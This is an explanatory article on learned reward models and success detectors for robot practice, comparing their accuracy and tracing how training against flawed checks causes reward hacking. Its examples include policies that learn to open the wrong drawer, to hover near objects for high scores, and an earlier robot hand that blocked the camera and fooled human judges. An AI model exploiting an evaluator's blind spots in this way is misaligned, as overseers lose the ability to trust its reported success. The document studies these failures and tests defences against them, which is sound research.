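The correlation between scores and time in successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 for all three versions of Robometer. A model can therefore closely track progress through a successful attempt and still be poor at distinguishing it from a failed one. Robot practice depends on that distinction, so a high correlation on demonstrations is weak evidence that a reward model is ready for use.

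Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to train a real arm, starting from π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence. Robometer supplied the reward and decided when an attempt had succeeded, while a person only reset the scene. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes with Robometer, and reached 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

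RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. However, the comparison used RoboReward's smaller version, which had done better than the larger one in Robometer's tests but worse on RoboReward's own benchmark. The comparison also relied on RoboReward to decide when an episode was finished, although it was designed to score episodes that had already ended.

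Cloth was difficult for Robometer too. Its average F1 score for detecting failures, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 on 100 episodes from seven tasks, but only 0.58 for folding a towel. According to the paper, the model also has no direct information about contact forces or how secure a grip is, so it may miss a failure until the result becomes visible.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, instead trained separate models for comparison, progress and completion. When they used the progress model to select and weight a robot's own attempts for imitation, success rose on all four real tasks. For opening a drawer, it rose from 28 to 37 out of 60, but fell to 11 when they used scores from the untrained base model.

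### How the newest general models score

RoboReward, Robometer and the progress model from Wu and colleagues each came first in their own developers' comparisons. Navasardyan and colleagues ran a more neutral test, since they evaluated existing detectors instead of training a new one. Their benchmark contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally. They score each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it identifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

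Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, came first with 77%. RoboReward 8B scored 62%, and every detector trained specifically to find robot failures scored below every general model except the smallest. Gemini 3 Flash had come only twelfth on RoboReward's benchmark, possibly in part because RoboReward's test videos came largely from the same datasets as its training videos. That benchmark also had models choose one of five scores rather than answer yes or no.

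Performance depended more on what the video had to show than on the type of robot. Models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks where success depended on contact, for example on whether a part was fully in place. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to judge the attempt a success, and more reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best model's score by about two percentage points.

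The newest scores come from *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), which trained an open model to estimate the probability that an attempt succeeded and compared it with several leading general models in October 2026. The figures below are balanced accuracies on two test sets. The first contains attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm, and the second covers several robots and laboratories.

| Model | Frames from main camera | SO-101 arm, 268 episodes | Mixed set, 459 episodes |
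|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's starting model | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Robometer-4B | Full video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The general models received fewer frames, and the ten-frame models also received final pictures from any extra cameras. More frames would probably help a little, since RoboJev's starting model scored 77.4% on the mixed set with four frames and 79.4% with ten. Robometer's low figures partly reflect the cut-off between yes and no. On the mixed set, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time, so a better cut-off would raise its accuracy.

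RoboJev's training data included other attempts by SO-101 arms, which explains its lead on the first set. That training did not help on the mixed set, where the starting model did slightly better than RoboJev. But the general models, which Chen had not trained on either set, also scored about 14 to 18 points lower on the mixed set, so it seems to be harder, not just less familiar to RoboJev. Chen reports that wrist-camera views and longer tasks such as stirring and folding remain difficult.

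A third set consisted of 200 videos that robot users had shared online. The person who labelled them could not tell whether the attempt had succeeded in 65 of them, about a third. Each of the four general models judged more than 92% of the other 135 correctly. Better models may close the remaining gap on those clear videos, but even a human lacked the evidence to judge the other 65.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that a reward model can give contradictory scores to the same episode when the instruction is paraphrased. A robot in a home would face this problem constantly, because people might say "fold the shirt" or "get that shirt folded", and both should earn the same reward.

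Speed and cost, at least, are no longer much of an obstacle. RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second per verdict, and Chen estimates the computing cost at 19 cents per thousand verdicts. Running a robot through a thousand attempts at a chore would cost far more than judging them.

### How much accuracy does practice need?

A judge that is right 77% of the time may seem good enough to train a robot, but early in practice most of the attempts it passes will be failures. If a policy succeeds in a share *p* of attempts, and the judge recognises a share *s* of successes and a share *f* of failures, then the share of passed attempts that really succeeded is

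*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The table assumes that the judge is equally good at recognising successes and failures.

| Policy's true success rate | Real successes among passes, 77% judge | Real successes among passes, 95% judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 46% | 83% |
| 50% | 77% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Beginning with imitation also helps because a policy that already succeeds half the time produces many more real successes for the judge to find. The rows with low success rates matter most for a new chore, where the robot has few demonstrations to copy and its first attempts usually fail.

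A robot can still learn from practice with a fairly inaccurate judge if the judge's errors are random. The judge that is 77% accurate gives a success an average reward of 0.77 and a failure 0.23, so success is still rewarded more. But near a success rate of 50%, engineers relying on its judgments would need about 3.4 times as many attempts to detect an improvement as they would with a perfect judge.

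Errors that repeat are a more serious problem, and the tendency to pass unclear attempts suggests that many do. If a judge gives a full score every time the arm holds the monkey above the towel, the policy gets no extra reward for letting go.

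## What happens when a robot trains against a flawed check?

Early in practice, even a fairly accurate check passes more failures than successes. If a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the check passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures, only 32% of the attempts it passes are successes.

An engineer can also work backwards to find how accurate the check has to be. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, the check passes a share *s* of the successes, and the engineer wants a share *g* of the passes to be real, the check can pass at most this share of failures:

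*ps*(1 − *g*) / [*g*(1 − *p*)].

For *g* = 90%, the limit is 10% when the policy succeeds half the time, but about 0.5% when it succeeds one time in 20. The check therefore has to be most accurate when the robot succeeds least often. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, RoboReward passed 6 successful attempts and 45 failed ones while a real arm practised, so only 12% of its passes were correct. Robometer passed 18 successful attempts and no failed ones.

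### Random errors and repeated errors

A robot can still improve when most of the attempts that pass the check are failures. Suppose engineers discard every attempt that fails the check and train the policy to reproduce the rest in the same proportions. If the check passes a random 10% of failures, each round multiplies the odds of success by nine.

Now suppose the check makes just as many mistakes at the start, but it passes every failure of one kind, such as opening the wrong drawer, and rejects all other failures.

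| Success rate | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 5% | 32% | 81% | 97% |
| Errors all on one kind of failure | 5% | 32% | 30% | 28% |

In the second row, only successes and wrong-drawer openings remain after the first round. The check passes 90% of the successes and all of the wrong-drawer openings, so further practice makes the policy slightly worse. Yet both checks would have scored the same on an accuracy test using the original policy.

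Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the random case for language models that learn from right-or-wrong verdicts. In their model, the outcome depends on

*J* = share of successes passed − share of failures passed.

If *J* is positive, training drives the success rate towards 100%, and the errors affect only how long this takes. If *J* is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the model does not improve. If *J* is negative, training makes the model worse. In experiments where a small language model learned to write Python programs from partly falsified verdicts, the effect of training also changed from improvement to decline at zero. The mathematical results depend on the model succeeding at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no success to reinforce.

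*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for checking errors when a model is trained to write code. The best average score on the unit tests was 0.89 when the check wrongly passed 5% of bad programs and wrongly failed 5% of good ones, and 0.87 when both rates were 30%. In both studies, though, the researchers added the errors at random, so the model could not learn which wrong programs would pass. A camera with no view behind the gripper makes the same mistake every time, so a robot could learn which failures will pass.

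### High scores without success

Reinforcement learning tends to produce whatever behavior a reward model overrates. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SOLE-R1* on 40 tasks, six on a real arm and the rest in four simulators. The robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations or human labels. Their only reward was a model's score for the video of their attempts.

The researchers' own reward model, SOLE-R1, is a version of Qwen3-VL trained to describe what has changed in a video before it estimates progress. Robots trained with its scores reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks using GPT-5 and 5 using Gemini 3 Pro. Robometer, RoboReward and other specialised reward models produced almost no success outside one of the simulators.

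To find out why, Schroeder and colleagues compared each model's progress scores with the real progress in the simulator or on the robot. Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models came from high scores for policies that hardly ever succeeded. When SOLE-R1 failed, its scores were usually low, which correctly indicated that the task was unfinished, but they were too flat or noisy to guide the policy any further.

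The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand. In 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's, the main error was reporting a success that the video contradicted. For example, a model might treat an object hidden by the gripper as lifted. The figure for SOLE-R1 was 9%, and its most common error was missing a brief event, such as a latch coming loose. These percentages are rough because the 100 attempts were spread across all the models.

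The comparison comes from SOLE-R1's developers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from 2025, and newer general models, which judge recorded attempts more accurately, would probably do better. Starting from random movement is also an extreme test, because real successes are very rare at first and the robot produces many scenes unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Even a robot that starts from demonstrations can go wrong when it trains against a flawed check. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to place a nut on a peg, with a vision-language model judging success at every step. The model's reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

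Their test of the judge helps explain this. On clips cut from three demonstrations, the judge passed 0.6% of those that showed a finished task and 5.3% of those that did not. *J* was therefore negative, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that training will then make a policy worse. The judge was right about most clips, but only because most showed an unfinished task and it rejected nearly every clip.

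*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) had already argued that false positives from vision-language models are more common and potentially more harmful than false negatives. According to Lee and colleagues, false positives can do more harm because rewarding a failure reinforces the wrong behaviour, while missing a success only weakens the learning signal.

Training does not always expose such faults. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), simulated agents trained only on rewards from a vision-language model also improved on the true reward. The researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Longer training might have given a different result, but the experiment shows a policy can improve considerably with an imperfect reward.

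### The wrong drawer

Success and reward hacking can also increase together, which makes the problem harder to notice. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL) studied this with a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open, and as a wrong-drawer failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator measured both distances, but the reward model received only eight pictures and the instruction.

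After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it with different rewards for 5,040 practice attempts each and tested them from the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward during practice | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
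| Simulator's measurement of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

All five runs with Robometer raised both success and wrong-drawer failures, so an engineer who tracked only the success rate would have thought that practice was going well. Practice with the ground-truth reward, which measured the drawer directly, raised success at least as much but left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged, so the practice method itself did not cause the increase in those failures.

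The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for the original policy and 120 for each reward. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials and succeeded in 10.8%. After simulated practice with Robometer, the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% and the success rate was 17.5%. After practice with the ground-truth reward, the rates were 10.0% and 20.0%. The 95% interval for the 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the size of the effect on the real robot is uncertain.

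### Why overall accuracy hid the fault

A standard measure of a reward model is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the original policy's attempts. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with only the wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC fell to 0.539.

The overall figure was high because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. Most of the others had made little progress and were easy to mark down, with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

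(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Another test of Robometer used the same recordings but changed the instruction to "open the top drawer". Attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that opened the top one (0.60). When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero. Robometer's scores therefore depended on whether the task was to open a drawer, but did not reliably distinguish the correct drawer from the wrong one.

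A reward model with low average prediction error may still lead to a poor policy. Luo and colleagues cite this theoretical result from *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a reward model should score successes at 1 and failures at 0, but it scores successes at 0.95 and gives a 1 to a rare failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. It scores all other failures correctly. If 10% of attempts succeed, the model's average error is only 0.006. Yet a policy trained to maximize the score with no other constraint would produce the rare failure every time.

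### Which behaviours become more common?

Training usually does have a limit, in the form of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This makes it possible to estimate which behaviours will spread. Write π₀(τ) for the probability of attempt τ before training, π(τ) for its probability afterwards and *r*(τ) for its reward. Training then maximises

Σ π(τ)*r*(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)].

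The first sum is the average reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the penalty for moving.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another cannot raise the total. Adding a little probability to attempt τ changes the total at the rate

*r*(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] − β,

so this rate must be the same for every attempt. If it were higher for one attempt than for another, a shift between them would help. Rearranging and taking exponentials gives

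π(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(*r*(τ)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same rule applied earlier to a language model's answers.

The drawer task has three outcomes. The calculation below uses the starting rates and Robometer's mean scores, treats the score as constant within each outcome, and sets β to 0.5.

| Outcome | Before | Mean score | exp(score/0.5) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
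| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

The actual policies ended at about 27% success and 25% wrong-drawer failures, so even this crude version comes close. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow because they replace low-scoring failures. At the start of training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its mean score is above the average for all attempts, here 0.32, so wrong-drawer failures grow even though Robometer scores the wrong drawer slightly below the right one.

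With stronger training, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. In other experiments by Luo and colleagues, training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, which the policy turned into movements. Training settled on the highest-scoring sequences, which mostly opened the wrong drawer. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A drop in success like this is easier to notice than a harmful behaviour that spreads while success is still rising.

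The rule also correctly predicted the results of a second task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with another cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube directly replaced stacking the right one, and the researchers compared the scores of those two outcomes. In one of three arrangements, Robometer gave wrong stacks a higher score (0.67) than correct ones (0.55), and training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two arrangements, the rule predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared.

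### Testing the reward before practice

This suggests a test that engineers can do before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another kind of failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, the reward needs fixing.

The test used 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label by hand and far fewer than the 5,040 in one training run. Its predictions were correct for all nine of Luo and colleagues' full training studies, seven of them made in advance. The test also gave the right warning for videos of the real arm, where Robometer gave the original policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all of that policy's attempts.

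All nine studies used the same two simulated tasks, so it is unclear how well the test works elsewhere. Whoever runs the test also has to know which failure to look for. A test for wrong drawers wouldn't show whether the robot had scratched the right one. The test also can't measure the score of a failure that first appears during practice.

### Changing the pictures

If a reward model gives credit for moving the wrong object, one solution is to remove that movement from the pictures it scores. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the pictures again and gave them to Robometer. An attempt that had wrongly opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have opened nothing.

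Practice with these pictures raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. These results were almost the same as with the ground-truth reward. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had caused trouble, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real arm, the new drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the earlier Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

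A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, failed on the drawer task. Of the original policy's 88 successes, 85 had also nudged another drawer, so the rule withheld the reward for nearly all of them. After practice, the policy succeeded only 25 times in 512 attempts.

Re-rendering works only in a simulator, because it needs the position of every object. It also hides side effects. If a laundry robot knocked over a glass that the instruction did not mention, the new pictures would show the glass upright, and nothing in them would lead the reward model to lower the score.

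### Showing the reward model more failures

Another approach is to train the reward model to recognise failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that the shortage of failures in robot datasets makes reward models score attempts too highly. They tested three models on attempts from RoboArena. The models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as people 72% to 77% of the time on picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% of the time on tasks with tools. In another test, a robot was told to avoid a bowl but knocked a lid against it, and all three models kept raising the robot's score.

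Tian and colleagues then gave GPT-5 examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks the model was judging, so a new chore would need its own.

Schroeder and colleagues tested the same idea in training. They removed the realistic failed attempts from SOLE-R1's training data but kept videos that ran partly backwards. Reward hacking became much more common. A robot could earn a high score by hovering near an object or lining up with it, presumably because the reward model had trained on too few attempts that began this way and then failed.

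Luo and colleagues also trained a small success detector for the drawer task on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled, including some by policies that had already trained on learned rewards. In a second version of the task, practice with this detector raised success by 15.8 points and lowered wrong-drawer failures by 1.2 points. Practice with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. This is strong evidence that labelled failures help, but the detector covered only one task, so engineers would again need labels for each new task.

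Tian and colleagues discuss the objection that more examples of failure cannot help when the pictures lack the evidence. They reply that people judged these attempts correctly without sensing force or touch. That reply is reasonable for spilled nuts or a displaced bowl. It is less convincing for a loose screw, because RoboArena's evaluators had run the robots themselves and had presumably seen more than the cameras recorded.

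### Better prompts and stricter thresholds

Gumbsch and colleagues left the judging model unchanged and used a few demonstrations to improve its prompt. A second vision-language model rewrote the prompt based on the judge's mistakes, and the new prompt replaced the old one if it scored better on clips from the demonstrations. The score was the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejected, plus one hundredth of the share of finished clips that it passed. A prompt could therefore score well even if the judge missed many successes, as long as it passed few unfinished clips.

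The original prompt for the nut task described the task only as picking up a nut and placing it on a peg. The new prompt described how both objects looked, required the nut to rest on the peg without a visible gap, and had the judge look only at the last picture. With the new prompt, the judge passed 14.9% of finished clips and none of the unfinished ones.

Even a judge that misses most successes can be useful. On another task, with a square nut, the new prompt cut the share of finished clips that the judge passed from 33.3% to 6.7%, and the share of unfinished clips that it passed from 1.4% to zero, yet the policy learned better with the new prompt. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with the new prompt than with the original, and similar to its success rate with a ground-truth reward.

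Some of the new prompts were odd. One called a blue stick red, and another counted a mug as in place only if a small green dot was visible near the coffee machine. These prompts matched how the model interpreted those particular scenes, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that a prompt may stop working if the scene looks different during practice. Unfinished parts of good demonstrations also include few of the mistakes a learning robot makes.

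Engineers can also raise the threshold at which the judge passes an attempt. *VLAW* (2026) describes a model that passed too many failures when it answered only yes or no. The researchers then accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand. A higher threshold would help much less with the wrong drawer, because Robometer gave successes and wrong-drawer failures nearly the same scores.

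### Limiting how far the policy moves

A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. In the worked example, when β is doubled to 1, success rises to 23% instead of 30%, and wrong-drawer failures rise to 18% instead of 23%.

The second version of the drawer task shows the same trade-off over time. A quarter of the way through training with Robometer, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7. By the end, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Stopping early would have prevented some of those failures but lost most of the gain in success. A limit on change is still a sensible precaution against a collapse in success, but it does not correct the reward.

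### Watching a sample of attempts

People can catch some of these faults without labelling every attempt. If a share *q* of the passes are false, the chance of finding at least one false pass among *n* randomly chosen ones is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If half the passes are false, a person who watches 20 of them will almost certainly notice. If a fault affects only 5% of passes, the person needs to watch 59 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

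The highest-scoring attempts are also worth watching, because training makes attempts like them more common. Of 20,992 attempts in the second version of the drawer task, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-drawer failures, so watching those 16 would have revealed the problem.

Someone has to repeat the audit during practice, because the policy's mistakes change as it learns. Attempts in RL-100 lasted 44 seconds on average, and watching 59 of that length takes about 43 minutes. Auditing a hundred chores five times each would take about 360 hours, a small fraction of the work of labelling every attempt. But the auditor may need a better view than the reward model had. When OpenAI's robot put its hand between the camera and the object, it also fooled the people judging the video.

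## Can a robot set its own practice tasks and grade them?

All the checks described so far use a goal that a person chose. A robot that sets its own goals can choose only those it can check. It usually takes a situation it has already produced, such as a block lying at the left edge of the table, and makes that the goal of another attempt. The robot recorded its sensor readings at the time, so the new attempt succeeds if it reproduces them.

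### Treating a miss as a hit

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, used this trick to learn from failures. Suppose a simulated arm has to push a box to the right side of a table, but the box ends up on the left. With a sparse reward, the attempt earns nothing. Yet the same movements would have been a perfect way to get the box to the left. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) therefore stores the episode twice:

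1. with the original goal, so that every step has a reward of −1
2. with the box's final position as the goal, so that the last step has a reward of 0.

The policy takes the goal as an input, so the two records don't conflict. The goal doesn't affect the physics, so the second record is as accurate as the first.

In symbols, each goal *g* has a test *f*_g(*s*) that gives 1 if state *s* meets the goal and 0 otherwise. HER also needs a function *m* that turns any state into a goal which that state meets:

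*f*_m(s)(*s*) = 1 for every *s*.

For the box, *m*(*s*) is simply its position, and the test is whether the box lies within a set distance of the goal.

A puzzle with a row of switches shows how much HER helps. Each move flips one switch, and the goal is a random pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so a program that starts with random moves will almost never reach the goal. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for up to 13 switches without HER and up to 50 with it. The simulated arm also learned to push, slide and lift objects almost perfectly with HER, and learned none of these tasks without it. Dense rewards based on distance failed on all three tasks. In some of those runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because a clumsy push reduced its reward.

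The simulator supplied the box's exact position throughout. To try the lifting policy on a real arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre added to its inputs.

### Goals made from pictures

A robot without such a position estimate could use whole pictures as goals, but it would need a way to measure how close one picture is to another. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly. If a black puck covers 10 pixels of a white, 10,000-pixel image, with brightness running from 0 to 1, moving the puck to a spot that doesn't overlap the old one changes 20 pixels by 1 each. The sum of squared differences is then 20, however far the puck moved. Dimming the lights by 5% changes nearly all the pixels by 0.05, which gives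 a sum of about 25, so a slightly dimmer picture with the puck in the right place counts as further from the goal than a picture with the puck in the wrong place.

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, instead trained a network to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from it. Their method, RIG, draws new lists at random as practice goals. The reward is

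*r* = −‖*e*(*s*) − *e*(*g*)‖,

where *e*(*s*) and *e*(*g*) are the lists for the current picture and the goal. A real arm trained this way pushed a puck to within 4.5 centimetres of its target on average, compared with 14.9 for a version of HER that compared pixels. The researchers measured those distances by hand, because the robot had no record of where the puck really was.

The distance between compressed images is a better measure, but it still measures how pictures differ, and a crooked collar may change a picture very little. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that RIG also assumes the robot can reach any state in its data at any time. If the data include pictures of a red cup and today's cup is blue, some of the goals will be impossible.

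Another problem is that a robot mostly collects pictures of things it can already do. In *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019), the goals drawn without a correction almost always showed a closed door, because the robot had rarely opened it. Skew-Fit gives rare pictures more weight by multiplying each picture's weight by *q*(*s*)^α, where *q*(*s*) is the estimated frequency of the pictured state *s* and α is negative. If the door is open in 2% of pictures, α = −0.5 raises the share of open-door goals to about 12%, and α = −1 to 50%.

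Pong and colleagues justify this with a measure of how much control the robot has:

*H*(*G*) − *H*(*G*|*S*).

The first term is large when the goals *G* are varied. The second is small when the robot's goal can be inferred from the final state *S*, as it can when the robot reliably reaches its goals. Without the first term, a robot could do well by setting itself the same easy goal every time.

With Skew-Fit, a real arm began to open a door after about three hours and succeeded 95% of the time after about five and a half. With RIG alone, the arm didn't start to open it until five hours had passed. Nobody gave either robot a reward for opening the door, though people judged the test attempts by eye.

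Covering every reachable state evenly is poor preparation for housework, however. If one in 10,000 arrangements of a shirt counts as folded, a robot that gave them all equal weight would aim for a fold about once in 10,000 attempts. At 850 attempts a day, the rate AutoEval managed with a drawer, the robot would try to fold the shirt about once every 12 days. An owner could later give it a picture of a folded shirt as a goal, but it would have had hardly any practice at folding one.

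### One policy sets goals for another

Asymmetric self-play is a way to find goals that are difficult but possible. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI trained two policies, called Alice and Bob, to control identical simulated arms. Alice moves the objects on a table for a fixed time, and their final positions become the goal. Bob then starts from the same initial scene and tries to move the objects to those positions.

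Alice earns 1 point for any valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails to reach it. Bob earns 1 point for each object in place and 5 more when all of them are. Alice's training therefore favours goals that Bob cannot yet reach. These goals are always possible, because Alice has just reached them herself. When Bob fails, he uses her movements as a demonstration and learns to imitate them. Without this step, he failed at every test task.

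Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks, although none of the test tasks appeared explicitly in training. A policy trained directly on a mixture of those tasks made no progress. A larger version of Bob, trained with up to ten objects, could set a table, but it had trouble capturing a rolling ball and stacking more than three blocks in order.

This method comes closest to AlphaZero's self-play, and it also depends on easy checking and exact resets. The simulator reports every object's position and angle, which makes Bob's result easy to check, and it can return the table to exactly the state from which Alice began. Plappert and colleagues say the method has to run in simulation because it needs these resets. The method also does nothing to make Alice's goals useful. One goal Alice found was a tower of blocks that stayed up because the arm was leaning on it.

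### Asking a language model what to practise

Language models can propose more useful tasks, because they have trained on a lot of text about what people do with cups and sponges. Google DeepMind tried this on a large scale in *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024). A robot drove around an office building until it found some objects, and a vision-language model described them. A language model then proposed tasks under a list of written rules, which excluded sharp and fragile objects and anything that needed two arms. When prompted a second time, the model either rejected each task or assigned it to a human operator, a scripted picking routine or a learned policy.

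Over seven months, 53 robots collected about 77,000 episodes with more than 6,650 different instructions. One person could supervise three to five mobile robots. But success was rare except when a person was steering:

| Who or what controlled the robot | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking routine | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% |
| Learned policy (RT-2) | 936 | 4.7% |

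About 23% of AutoRT's episodes succeeded. Human operators supplied 4% of the episodes and 14% of the successes. Ahn and colleagues assessed the data mainly by its variety. They also tested whether it improved a policy, but they describe that test as preliminary. AutoRT largely solved the problem of finding tasks to practise, but its robots did not improve by grading their own attempts.

Two systems from the same period did feed a robot's attempts back into training. For RoboCat (2023), DeepMind's engineers fine-tuned a copy of a general policy on demonstrations of a new task, let the copy practise, and added recordings of its attempts to the training data for the next general policy. People still chose the tasks and gave the first demonstrations. In SOAR (2024), a vision-language model proposed tasks and judged the results. The policy learned to reach the scene shown in a goal image, so it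 could also use hindsight relabelling, which treats the scene an attempt ended in as its goal and therefore works even when the model's verdict is wrong.

### Counting the steps that remain

Demonstrations can supply a grade as well as movements to copy. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a vision-language model to predict how many steps remained before a demonstrator reached the goal. Write *d*(*o*, *g*) for the average predicted number of steps from picture *o* to goal *g*. The reward for a movement is the drop in that number:

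*r* = *d*(*o*ₜ, *g*) − *d*(*o*ₜ₊₁, *g*).

If the predicted number of steps left falls from 40 to 37, the robot gets a reward of 3. If the robot then drops a peg and the prediction jumps to 80, it loses about 43. The attempt counts as a success once the prediction falls below a very small number. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this more reliable than training the model to judge success with a yes or no.

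They explain the reward by setting *V* = −*d* and splitting it in two:

*r* = (1 − γ)*V*(*o*ₜ₊₁) + [γ*V*(*o*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*o*ₜ)].

The part in square brackets is a potential-based bonus, a type studied by Ng, Harada and Russell that guides learning without changing the best policy. The other part rewards the robot for staying in situations from which the demonstrators usually finished soon. So the demonstrations define success, and anything that didn't slow the demonstrators down, such as a scratch on the table, has no effect on the reward.

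In LanguageTable, a set of tasks in which a robot arm follows spoken or written instructions to push blocks, self-graded practice raised success from 45% to 75% while adding only 10% to the robot's time. Eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. A person watched several robots at once and could end an episode if one got into a bad position. These results are good evidence that self-graded practice can help more than further imitation, at least on tasks where a picture shows most of what matters.

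### Starting the next attempt

A robot that can grade its own work still needs the scene reset between attempts, for example by putting a block back. ENPIRE's coding agents wrote a reset routine for each task. Other researchers have tried to make resets part of the practice. In 2020 Zhu and colleagues trained a robot hand without manual resets by alternating attempts at the task with movements that disturbed the scene, so that new attempts began from varied positions. A classifier trained on pictures of the finished task supplied the reward. In 2024 Mendonca and colleagues had a four-legged robot with an arm practise chores such as moving chairs and sweeping. Their system steered the robot back towards objects and kept it from lingering near a finished state. Success averaged about 80% over four tasks.

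The simplest arrangement uses tasks that undo each other. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used four such pairs: putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking two cubes, opening and closing a drawer, and hanging a mug on a stand and removing it. They argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn. Their system, FIND, leaves the scene as it is and chooses a task that is possible from there.

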